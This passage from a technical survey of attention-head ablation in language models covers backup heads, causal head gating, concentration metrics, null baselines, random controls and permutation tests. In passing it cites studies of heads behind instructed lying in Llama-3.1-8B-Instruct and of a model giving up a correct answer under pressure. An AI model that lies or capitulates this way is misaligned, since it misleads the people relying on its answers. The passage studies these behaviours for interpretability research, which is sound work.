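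A much simpler method, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers, also did nearly as well, with a score of 0.93 and no ablation. This seems to conflict with the claim that backups are invisible in an intact model. The method may work here because the backups are active on the same prompts as the name movers, and it cannot show that one head takes over for another.

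When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the recovered heads at their normal outputs, 55% of the self-repair disappeared, which is evidence that those heads take over from the name movers. Freezing random heads instead had no such effect. The remaining 45% presumably comes from normalisation, erasure or heads the ranking missed.

The recovered heads also change the estimate of how much the whole group matters. Zeroing only the name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.53 by 0.22, while zeroing the recovered heads as well lowered it by 1.76. Part of this is general damage, because zeroing random heads along with the name movers lowered it by about 1.0, with large variation between draws. The model still preferred the right name on 70% of prompts with both groups zeroed. Replacing the recovered heads with the same number of heads from an ordinary single-head ranking cut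 this to 24%, but Gong and colleagues argue that those heads belong to the core of the circuit, so a larger drop doesn't show that the added heads are backups.

The method needs a good starting set, and its score fell to 0.60 when it had to find the main heads itself. It also adds less when the redundant heads are all active in the intact model, as with induction heads, which continue a sequence the model has seen before. In GPT-2 small, removing the four known induction heads reduced the log-probability of the right continuation by 0.27, and also removing the heads the method found reduced it by 8.5. But across eight other models, taking the next heads from an ordinary ranking of induction heads worked about as well. On a task that depends mainly on MLP layers, the method found no useful backups among the heads.

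### A learned gate for every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, search for a working set of heads by gradient descent. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1, freeze the model's own weights, and adjust all the gates together so that the model predicts the target text well. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

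The first term rewards good predictions. The second pushes every gate slightly up if $\lambda$ is positive and slightly down if it is negative. Nam and colleagues clip this second term so that it can't outweigh the first.

They fit the gates three times. The first fit, with $\lambda = 0$, gives the other two a common starting point. The second pushes the gates open, and the third pushes them closed. A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays open in the third fit, *interfering* if its gate stays closed in the second, and *irrelevant* if its gate goes the way it is pushed in both.

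If heads A and B are redundant, so that either alone is enough, the fit with downward pressure can close one gate but must keep the other open. One head is then labelled facilitating and the other irrelevant, and a different random seed may swap the labels. If both heads are needed, both gates stay open in every fit, so repeating the fit with different seeds can separate indispensable heads from replaceable ones.

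Nam and colleagues ran it with ten seeds on four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the models.

| Task | Heads that facilitate in all ten runs | Heads that facilitate in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

They conclude that the models contain many sufficient sets of heads with little overlap. These figures should be compared with a baseline, because over ten runs even a fairly stable procedure will select many heads at least once. In the syntax task, about 26% of heads were facilitating overall. If each run chose 26% of the heads at random, 95% of heads would appear at least once and practically none would appear every time. If every run found the same set, both figures would be 26%. The observed results lie between these extremes, and the mathematics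 results are much closer to a fixed set than the syntax results are.

Some of the variation might also come from fits that converge to poor solutions. Testing each selected set on new prompts, with all other heads removed, would show whether it is sufficient. Because closing a gate zero-ablates its head, the gates may stay open for heads that supply only a constant offset.

The results partly agree with activation patching. On word tasks such as producing antonyms, and on abstract patterns such as ABA, heads identified by patching had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score across 10 or 20 fits, because a head left out in one fit may be essential to the set found in another.

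They also fitted gates that had to preserve performance on one version of a task while destroying it on another. One version taught the task through ten examples, and the other described it in an instruction with a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. With plurals as the sixth task, gates that suppressed learning from instructions cut accuracy on the instruction prompts from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%. Gates that suppressed learning from examples cut accuracy with examples to 0%, but they also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The two abilities seem to rely on partly separate heads, and how separate they are depends on the task.

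### Which joint method is worth its cost

Testing every pair of heads in a model with 1,024 heads would take 523,776 passes per prompt, so no practical method does this. The table compares the practical methods for a model of that size.

| Method | Cost | What it requires | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the top heads together | One extra pass per prompt | A ranking of single heads | A first check for redundancy |
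| Attribution patching before and after removing the main heads | Two forward and two backward passes per prompt | The main heads and a score with a gradient | A cheap search for backups |
| Conditional co-ablation | About 2,000 passes per prompt | The main heads | Measuring the backups' actual effects |
| Random subsets with a regression | 10,000 passes per prompt | An ablation the model can tolerate in most heads at once | Flat profiles with no obvious main heads |
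| Causal head gating | Minutes of fitting, repeated over several seeds | A set of prompts with target answers | Long or varied answers without contrast pairs |

The first check takes little enough compute to run every time. If removing any one of five heads worsens the metric by only 0.1, but removing all five worsens it by 2.0, the heads cover for one another. If five heads have large direct effects but removing them all does little harm, something outside the set is making up for them. This happens with the name movers, and the next step is to search for backup heads. One can start with gradients and run exact ablations only on the heads that rise in the ranking. Full conditional co-ablation doesn't take much compute either. Gong and colleagues scored all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts in six minutes on one GPU.

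Searching for backup heads makes no sense if there is no main set to remove, which leaves gates and random subsets. Gates suit worked solutions to mathematics problems, where nobody could write a matching contrast prompt for each step, but they only identify a set of heads that works, without measuring each head's contribution. Regression on random subsets gives every head a graded coefficient. Kim and colleagues needed 0.81 GPU-hours per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about 160 for 200 images. Since redundancy is only one possible reason for a flat profile, it is sensible to run the regression on a handful of prompts first and to compare the number of heads needed to reproduce the behaviour with the number needed to remove it.

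## Deciding whether a few heads dominate

No agreed cut-off separates a concentrated head profile from a diffuse one, and the rules used in different papers often measure different things. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026), which covers models trained on protein sequences, calls a model's heads concentrated if the best head overall is also the best head for at least 65% of individual proteins, and diffuse if that figure is 50% or less. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) keeps the 54 heads whose effect is at least 0.01. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the top heads for two tasks, and the number it counts as top grows roughly with the square root of the total number of heads, from 15 of 208 to 72 of 5,120.

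None of these numbers applies to another model or score. It helps to first apply each kind of rule to profiles whose shape we already know.

### Two profiles with the same total

Suppose a model has 1,024 heads whose effects on the score simply add up to 4.0.

- In profile A, three heads have effects of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and the other 1,021 heads share the remaining 1.3 equally.
- In profile B, 200 heads have an effect of 0.015 each, and the other 824 share the remaining 1.0 equally.

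The *top-k share* is the fraction of the total that the $k$ largest effects account for. If $|e_{(i)}|$ is the $i$-th largest absolute effect and $H$ is the number of heads, then

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|e_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{H}|e_{(i)}|}$$

Plotting $S_k$ against $k$ gives the *cumulative curve*. The formula uses absolute values because some heads lower the score. Without them, if one head adds 5 and another subtracts 1, the total is 4 and the first head's share is 125%.

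The *participation ratio* condenses the whole curve into one number:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i |e_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

If $n$ heads have equal effects and the rest have none, the ratio is $n$. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this ratio "effective heads" and uses it because the number of candidate heads varied and a fixed cut-off by count or share was hard to choose.

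For profile A, the sum of squares is 1.44 + 0.81 + 0.36 = 2.61, plus less than 0.002 from the small heads, so the ratio is 16/2.612, or about 6. For profile B, the ratio is 16/0.0462, or about 346. The table also includes a third case, in which no head has any effect and each measurement is a normally distributed random error.

| Measure | Profile A | Profile B | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 share | 67.5% | 1.1% | about 1.2% |
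| Participation ratio | 6 | 346 | about 650 |
| Heads needed for 50% of the total | 2 | 134 | about 245 |
| Heads needed for 80% of the total | 396 | 365 | about 516 |
| Heads more than two standard deviations from the mean | 3 | 200 | about 47 |

The top-3 share and the participation ratio both show a large difference between A and B, but the number of heads needed to reach 80% makes A look slightly more diffuse than B. This is because A's three large heads account for 67.5% of the total, and the rest must come from heads worth 0.0013 each. Reporting only the 80% figure would therefore hide the most important fact about A, that three heads dominate, so the whole curve, or at least several points on it, is worth reporting.

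The participation ratio can overstate how many heads dominate. Profile A has three dominant heads but a ratio of 6, because the small heads add a lot to the sum but almost nothing to the sum of squares. Without them the ratio would be 2.8.

A head's share of the effect means little without a baseline. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports the largest head's share of the absolute effect in small transformers with four heads and compares it with 25%, the share each head would have in an even split. The largest share was about 29% for intermediate digits of an addition in the standard model, and 57% to 63% when the MLP layers had less active capacity. But if the four heads' effects were pure noise, the largest share would still average a little under half, so 57% is less striking than it looks next to 25%.

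### Rules for picking out important heads

A *fixed share* rule counts a head if it accounts for at least, say, 5% of the total. In the example, the threshold is an effect of 0.2, which three heads in A and none in B reach. The rule is easy to interpret, but it depends on single-head scores, which are too low when heads compensate for one another.

Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect lies at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. In a normal distribution, 4.55% of values lie that far from the mean, so the rule would detect about 47 heads in a model with 1,024 even if the measured effects were only normally distributed noise. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, it would detect six or seven.

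This was probably not a problem in their own experiment on the indirect-object task, because every head the rule selected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already described. But the rule missed two of the three name movers.

We should expect the threshold to miss some heads, because a very large effect raises the standard deviation and therefore the threshold. In a model with 1,024 heads, one head with an effect of 10 puts the threshold at about 0.64, so heads with real effects of 0.5 go undetected.

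The rule also breaks down on broad profiles, where a slight change can cut the number of heads that pass from 200 to zero. In profile B, all 200 of the larger heads barely pass the threshold of 0.0148. If 210 heads shared the same 3.0 equally, none would pass, because they would make up more than a fifth of all the heads, and no more than a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two standard deviations above their mean.

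*Top-k* selection avoids this instability and can be used to choose candidates for further tests. But it always returns $k$ heads, so it can't show that a profile is concentrated.

*Significance* rules select heads whose effects are distinguishable from zero, given how much those effects vary between prompts. At the usual 5% level, 1,024 heads with no effect would yield about 51 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of heads to guard against even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sets the cut-off to keep the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the heads declared significant, at or below a chosen level.

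Both corrections limit false positives due to chance, but a head that passes either one may still have a tiny effect. If the standard error of each head's effect is 0.01, Benjamini–Hochberg would typically find the three large heads in profile A and almost none in profile B. With a standard error of 0.0001, all 1,024 heads would be significant in both profiles. Using more prompts lowers the standard error, so the number of significant heads depends on the number of prompts as well as on the model.

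The same confusion can arise with whole sets of heads. In profile B, fewer than 0.03% of random sets of five heads would match the effect of the top five, so the top five are highly significant, yet they account for only 1.9% of the total. Likewise, in the broad-tailed cases that Quirke audited, the selected sets of five heads still stood out from random sets.

### Measuring the curve by changing heads together

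In the example, the effects add up by assumption. Real heads interact, so adding their separate effects can give a badly wrong curve. The alternative is to remove or restore the top $k$ heads together in one run and repeat this for several values of $k$.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied instructed lying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ranked heads by patching one at a time, then copied the mean outputs of the top 1 to 30 heads from runs with an instruction to lie into runs with an instruction to be honest. A handful of heads produced most of the effect on the answer, and the same number of random heads produced almost none. This is evidence that those few heads are sufficient for most of the effect, but it doesn't show whether the model could still lie without them.

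Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, measured both. The model, Qwen3-14B, has 1,600 heads and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651 to hospital discharge summaries. It writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. The score is the logit of the chosen token minus a combined value for its competitors. Saha Roy removed sets of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and restored them by copying their outputs into the model's run on another patient's summary, at a point where the model had chosen a different character.

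| Heads changed | First letter: share lost | First letter: share restored | Later characters: share lost | Later characters: share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 1.61 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 2.21 | 0.89 |

A loss above 1 means the model switched to a competitor. Random sets of the same number of heads restored at most 0.09 of either choice, even with 100 heads.

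If "concentrated" requires a set of heads that restores 80%, the smallest tested set that qualifies has 40 heads for the first letter and 100 for later characters. For later characters, 40 heads restored 79%, so falling one percentage point short more than doubles the reported number. In both cases the behaviour depends on a small part of the model (40 heads are 2.5% of the total), but on considerably more than three heads.

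The effect of removing a large set of heads is also harder to interpret. When Saha Roy removed the 40 lowest-ranked heads for the first letter, the model lost 0.89 of its preference for the right one. These heads should oppose the choice, given their rank, and copying them into another summary did push the model away from it. Removing them still reduced the preference because the set was large enough to include heads whose removal damages the model in general.

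### Telling a diffuse profile from noise

Random error makes every profile look more diffuse than it is, because absolute errors add up across heads. Suppose each effect in the two example profiles has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Profile A's top-3 share then falls from 67.5% to about 25%, and its participation ratio rises from 6 to about 44.

For profile B, the ratio rises from 346 to about 638, close to the value of about 650 that pure noise gives. The ratio can therefore no longer distinguish 200 heads that each contribute a little from 1,024 heads that contribute nothing. The top-3 share couldn't distinguish these two cases even without the error.

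A simple check is to score all the heads twice, on two sets of prompts with different names and templates, and correlate the results. Pure noise gives a correlation near zero, which with 1,024 heads rarely falls outside ±0.06. Profile B with the same error would give about 0.23, which is clearly a signal even though hardly any single head is significant. If there is no correlation, the experiment was too small to show anything about the profile. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many prompts.

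### Effects that appear when nothing is being decided

A stable effect may still have nothing to do with the behaviour. Saha Roy tested this by running the same measurements at positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, with a random letter as the "answer". With the false discovery rate set at 5%, the procedure still classified 309 of the 1,600 heads as positive and 282 as negative.

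The 591 heads probably do change the logit of a random letter relative to its competitors, because removing a head changes many logits at once. Chance is a poor explanation, since the correction would usually have left no discoveries if no head had affected the score at these positions. So the test measured something different from what Saha Roy cared about.

The remedy was to subtract each head's average effect at these null events from its effect at real decisions:

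$$I_{\text{decision}} = I - I_{\text{null}}$$

As a check, Saha Roy applied the subtraction to one half of the null events, using the other half as the baseline, and the number of discoveries fell to zero. The ranking behind the table above uses the corrected values.

The same idea works for other behaviours if there are positions where the model produces similar text without making the relevant choice. For the indirect-object task, one could measure the logit difference between two names where no name is expected. A poorly chosen null event would subtract either too little or part of the behaviour itself, so the baseline needs to be chosen as carefully as a contrasting prompt.

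### Matched random heads

Removing almost any set of heads does some damage, so the effect of removing a selected set must be compared with that of removing other sets. These sets should be the same size and, because heads in some layers matter more than heads in others, should usually have the same number of heads in each layer. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) matches its random control sets this way and excludes the selected heads from them. It also removes every head in the layers concerned, which gives an upper bound.

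Comparing selected heads with random heads from the same layers can change the conclusion. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) removed selected heads from a vision-language model to make it less susceptible to misleading words in pictures. On the easy and medium questions, removing random heads from the same layers worked just as well, giving between one fewer and five more correct answers out of 3,166. On the hard questions, removing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers than removing random ones. However, each comparison used only one random set, so we can't tell how typical that set was.

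Comparing selected heads with a single random set can mislead, because random sets can vary widely in their effect. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, selected by how strongly they attend to the relevant part of a picture. In one test, they pushed the heads' attention towards the part of the picture with the right answer or towards a part with a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while single random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84. A researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded that the selected heads were far better than random or far worse.

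Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the model needed the heads, by blocking all of the heads' attention to the image. Two of the 12 sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. Sets built to cause general damage, including whole layers and random groups of up to 400 heads, scored at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the selected sets. Heads that do no better than random heads in a test of control can therefore still beat them in a test of necessity.

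The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the selected set, the usual p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is too high when testing 12 selected sets, so Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for the two strongest.

Some papers report how many standard deviations the selected set's effect lies above those of the random sets. This number is unreliable when there are few random sets. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) used five per test and got 36 in one case, which Xu attributes to the random sets happening to have nearly identical effects. In another case, the same ablation gave 1.95 when the measure was the model's loss and 52.5 when it was the logit of the correct token.

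A large gap between selected and random heads is convincing even with few random draws. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on grade-school maths problems by about 41%, while removing five random heads cut it by 6% on average, with a standard deviation of almost 6.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found eight heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B that make the model follow a statement in the prompt that contradicts what the model has memorised. Removing these heads reduced the measured signal by 0.638, compared with an average of 0.141 over 100 random sets of eight. Gupta and Gupta also added a second task, because a comparison with random heads doesn't show whether an effect is specific to the behaviour.

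They then removed the same heads while the model was recalling facts with no conflict. The logit difference fell by 0.35, compared with 6.76 on the conflict task. Removing the heads selected for recall lowered the logit difference by 6.79 on recall and 1.90 on the conflict task. The eight conflict heads therefore look quite specific to their task, and the recall heads somewhat less so.

### Permutation tests and how they mislead

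A permutation test shuffles the labels in an experiment many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a result as extreme as the real one. The test's usefulness depends on which labels the researcher shuffles.

Suppose we give each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads a random score and select the four highest. There are about 17 million ways to choose four heads from 144, and no other group has as high an average score. A test comparing the selected group with 10,000 random groups would almost certainly give p < 0.0001, even though the scores are meaningless, because we selected the heads for their high scores.

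*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports a test of this form for four heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to detect whether a word had appeared before. None of 10,000 random groups of heads matched their average selectivity. Further controls showed that one of the four attends strongly to all earlier text, including the repeated words. The permutation test could not have revealed this, because the head's score was in fact high.

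Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results also inflates significance. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that four heads important in ablations of Gemma 4 31B all ranked in the top 38 of 192 for copying text. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.0013. Correcting for the choice among three scores and three cut-offs raised it to 0.0133, which is about ten times higher but still below 0.05.

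A permutation test can also reject heads that may well carry real signal. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for heads whose outputs distinguish cases where a model gives up a correct answer under pressure from cases where it holds firm. They shuffled these outcomes within each question and required an actual score to exceed the mean of the shuffled scores by two standard deviations. The rule came from a scan of about thirty layers. When they applied it to hundreds of heads, it rejected what they consider real signal, because the shuffled scores had heavy tails. A few extreme shuffled scores can inflate the standard deviation and make the threshold too high.

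They also used a *max-statistic* threshold, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each of 200 shuffles, they recorded the highest score of any head in the model. A head's unshuffled score had to exceed 95% of these maxima. This accounts for the number of heads searched. With 1,024 independent and normally distributed scores, the threshold is about 3.9 standard deviations instead of two. The scores in this study measured only how well a head's output predicts the outcome, so neither threshold could show that the model uses the heads.

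Xu's study contains the reverse case, in which a group of heads passed a statistical test but failed the causal one. In OLMoE, a model that routes each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks, Xu grouped heads that focus their attention on the same inputs. These groups matched known types of heads 3.05 standard deviations better than groups from randomly divided inputs did. But the model's predictions improved when Xu removed the most promising group, so heads can be active together without jointly doing anything useful.

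The most demanding version repeats the whole selection on shuffled data. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied how the balance between two repeated symbols in a prompt shifts Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. They shuffled the pairing between prompts and conditions 99 times, rerunning their search for the best small set of heads each time. The set found in the real data did better than those found in the shuffled data, with p = 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles allow. Because every run repeated the search, chance could inflate the shuffled results as much as the real one, so this result avoids the circularity in the GPT-2 example. Only one of their four kinds of prompts varied enough for the test.

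### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) combined several of these checks in one small experiment. The experiment began with existing code for ablating heads, which turned out not to ablate them.

The code zeroed a block of 64 numbers in the layer's output, after the multiplication by the output matrix $W_O$. That multiplication mixes the heads, so every number in the output contains contributions from all 12. Removing one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the multiplication.

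Huang compared the two versions on a copying task in which the model sees four common words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. The effects of the 144 "heads" under the faulty version had a correlation of 0.057 with their effects under the correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The faulty results would not have looked wrong, because the faulty code, like the correct code, changed the model's output and produced a ranking.

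The second problem was that accuracy was too close to its limits to be a useful score. GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5% of the time, and in a comparison task it got no simple additions right. Huang instead used the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition.

Huang used the corrected code and this score to rank the heads on 100 copying prompts, then tested the top five on another 100. The rankings on the two halves had a Spearman correlation of 0.974, so noise was not a concern. Removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for sets of five random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected heads' average, which gives p = 0.001.

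The top five heads contribute about half of the total effect, if the average head has an effect of about 0.029. The 144 effects then add up to roughly 4.2, of which 2.06 comes from those five. This share is only a rough guide, because some effects are negative and cancel others. Huang also averaged the five heads' separate effects rather than removing the heads together, so we don't know how much copying depends on them as a group.

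Huang also tested whether the five heads matter for copying in particular, by subtracting each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones, with p = 0.078. Removing the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.273, two thirds of the effect on copying, although the model can't add. A larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, gave a difference of 0.056 and p = 0.274. The advantage over random heads held up in that run.

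There is good evidence that these heads affect copying, but no reliable evidence that they are specific to it. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything the model computes afterwards. The comparison is also imperfect because it uses a task the model can't do, which is a poor guide to which abilities an ablation harms. Huang did not repeat the test with mean ablation.

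On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the same procedure did find task-specific heads. The difference between the two tasks averaged 0.492 for the selected heads and 0.023 for random ones (p = 0.001). The checks can therefore support a claim of specificity as well as reject one.

### A procedure fixed in advance

*ObserverBench* (2026) separates the search for heads from the test. It ranks all 784 heads of a model by attention and ablates only the top 32, one at a time, on separate data. It then selects eight heads by a fixed rule that allows at most two per layer and uses the lower end of each head's estimated effect, which penalises uncertain estimates. Finally, it tests the eight together on 256 new prompts. Each selected head has a control head from the same layer with a similar attention pattern and output size, chosen without using the heads' effects.

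To decide whether a profile is concentrated, the same approach needs a test of sufficiency and a criterion for failure. For a model with 1,024 heads, the steps could be:

1. Before scoring any head, write down the score, the kind of ablation, the set sizes to test and the thresholds. Check on one layer that ablating a head removes that head's output and nothing else.
2. Score every head on two separate sets of prompts. If the scores don't correlate, collect more data before describing the profile at all.
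3. Subtract each head's effect at null events, then rank the heads.
4. On new prompts with different names and templates, remove the top 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 heads together. In separate runs, restore the same sets in the contrasting prompt.
5. Repeat this with at least 100 random sets of each size, matched by layer.
6. Remove the selected heads on a different task that the model can do.
7. Apply the thresholds and report the full curves, including the results for the random sets.

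With 100 pairs of prompts, the random sets take about 100,000 forward passes, roughly as many as exact patching of every head.

One could call the profile concentrated if intervening on ten heads, about 1% of the model's heads, can remove at least half of the behaviour and can also restore at least half, diffuse if intervening on even 100 heads can do neither, and intermediate otherwise. These thresholds are conventions. It is better to base them on the number of heads that the planned edit could change, although a concentrated profile doesn't guarantee that the edit will work.

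The rule's most important property is that it can return "no". Li and colleagues required a set of no more than 12 of Pythia-410M's 384 heads to remove at least 85% of an effect and restore at least 70%. With all the symbols of one kind placed first, a single head removed 91% and restored 97%. With the order reversed, the search reached the 12-head limit and removed only 66%, although it restored 76%. Random sets from the same layers removed about 4%, so those 12 heads clearly matter, but they did not meet the rule's standard for a small set that accounts for the effect.

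## Finding out why a head profile is flat

A flat head profile, in which all heads have small, similar scores, rules out a few dominant heads only if the experiment could have detected them. Such a profile can mean that the computation is spread over many heads, but it can also come from noise, a mixed set of prompts, heads that cancel or replace one another, or MLP layers that account for most of the behaviour. Researchers can check several of these explanations with results they have already saved.

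### Too little signal

An experiment with too few prompts gives a flat profile whatever the model does. The test is the split-half correlation from the last section.

A poor contrast can also make the profile flat. If the original prompts score 3.5 on average and the contrasting prompts score 3.1, all the heads together have only a 0.4 difference to account for. Better contrasting prompts will then help more than a larger set of prompts.

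### Prompts that rely on different heads

Suppose a set of prompts contains ten formats in equal numbers, and the model uses three different heads for each format, with no head shared between formats and each having an effect of 1.0 on its own format. Within a format, three heads account for the total effect. Averaged over the whole set, 30 heads have an effect of 0.1 each, the top three account for 10% of the total, and the participation ratio is 30 instead of 3. Splitting the prompts at random doesn't reveal that the formats use different heads, because both halves contain the same mix of formats and give the same flat profile.

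*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes a case from the indirect-object task. One feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on attention outputs seemed important on average across all the prompts, but its activations showed that it was involved in only one of the two prompt formats. That was the format where the subject's name comes first, as in "John and Mary … John", rather than second, as in "Mary and John … John".

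Comparing the profiles of different formats shows whether a flat profile is a mixture of formats that use different heads. In the example with ten formats and 1,024 heads, the profiles of any two formats have a correlation of about zero, while profiles computed from two halves of the same format's prompts are almost perfectly correlated. If the effect were spread over the same heads in every format, both correlations would be high. The comparison needs no new runs if the researcher has saved each head's effect on each prompt and not only the averages.

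If the formats are unknown, the researcher can cluster the prompts by their head effects. Clustering always returns groups, so the researcher has to confirm them on new prompts. In the discussion below the post, its author warns that testing one explanation after another for the variance would look like p-hacking, which means searching through analyses until one appears significant.

Circuits made of different heads can share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept a copying task fixed while changing the statistics of the input, and obtained circuits with different components. Heads with the attention pattern typical of induction were concentrated in the core that the circuits shared, and in Pythia-1.4B all 25 such heads were in it. To check for a shared mechanism, one can select heads on one format and remove them on another. If removing them does as much damage there, the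 formats probably share a mechanism, and their profiles differ mainly in less important heads.

### Effects that cancel

A head can have a large effect on every prompt and still average zero. Suppose a head always raises the logit of whichever name comes first, which adds 1.0 to the score when that name is the answer and subtracts 1.0 when it isn't. In a set balanced between the two name orders, the head's average effect is zero. Balancing is still right for measuring the behaviour as a whole, but it hides this head. A mean near zero with a large standard deviation across prompts suggests such a head, and you can test for one by averaging within each name order separately.

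The post on population statistics reports the same problem for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its answers. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect rose smoothly as the vector became stronger, but the vector moved the answer in the wrong direction on a significant fraction of the questions.

Effects can also cancel between heads. Suppose 20 heads add 0.5 each to the score and another 20 subtract 0.4 each. Removing all 40 lowers the score by only 10 − 8 = 2.0, which could suggest that the heads hardly matter, even though their absolute effects add up to 18. Pure noise also produces a large gap between the signed and absolute sums, so the gap is evidence of cancellation only if the heads keep their signs on new prompts.

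The test is to remove the positive heads in one run and the negative heads in another. In the example, the score would fall by 10 in the first run and rise by 8 in the second.

### A behaviour that MLP layers write

Attention heads move information to the last position, but the MLP layers may then turn it into an answer. In that case the heads' direct effects are small and their profile looks flat, while the MLP layers' direct effects are large. Direct logit attribution can show this with one forward pass per prompt, because it works for the outputs of MLP layers as well as heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives factual recall as an example of a capability that MLP layers carry.

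Patching every head at once can fail to show whether heads matter. Suppose two prompts of equal length name different landmarks and both end in "of". The embeddings at the last position are identical, so everything that differs there must have arrived through attention. Copying all the heads' outputs at that position from the first run into the second therefore reproduces the first run's prediction exactly, even if MLP layers work out the entire answer.

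The profile of total effects is more useful. For example, two heads might carry the landmark's identity to the last position, where later MLP layers convert it into a city. Those heads would have large total effects but almost no direct effect. The behaviour would then be concentrated in two heads, and the profile would have looked flat only because the researcher measured direct effects.

If the prompts instead differ in their last token, the MLP layers can use that token without attention, so patching every head may barely change the score. In that case, the head profile will be flat because the heads contribute little to the behaviour.

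An MLP layer can matter for a behaviour without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for pairs of tasks. MLP layers made up the vast majority of the components the two tasks shared, while attention heads appeared mainly among the components specific to one task. So if patching an MLP layer has a large effect, it is worth patching the same layer on a second task before attributing the behaviour to that layer.

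### Heads that cover for one another

Redundancy among heads flattens any profile made by ablating one head at a time. Heads are likely redundant if ablating them together has a far larger effect than their separate effects would suggest. Wang's study of GPT-2 small contains a clear example.

Wang grouped the heads using only the model's weights. For each pair in which an earlier head writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it, the study computes a coupling coefficient:

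$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the matrix through which the first head writes, $R$ is a matrix through which the second reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the second head reads nothing that the first one writes. It reaches 1 only if the first head writes in a single direction and the second reads only from that direction. Of the 28,512 connections, Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for pairs the same number of layers apart. A clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities, one of which had 30 heads and contained all five of the model's strongest induction heads.

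To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The *induction gain* is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In the intact model it was 12.40 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Wang then mean-ablated various sets of heads and, for each set, five random sets matched by size and layer.

| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed | Median of random sets |
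|---|---|---|---|
| The induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| A previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The remaining heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The previous-token head and the remaining heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

When Wang removes the previous-token head and the other 24 heads together, 72.9% of the gain is lost, but their separate effects add up to only 15.4%. This is strong evidence that they can compensate for one another's removal. Removing the 24 heads alone would not have distinguished them from random heads, because removing one of their five random control sets destroyed 36.1% of the gain.

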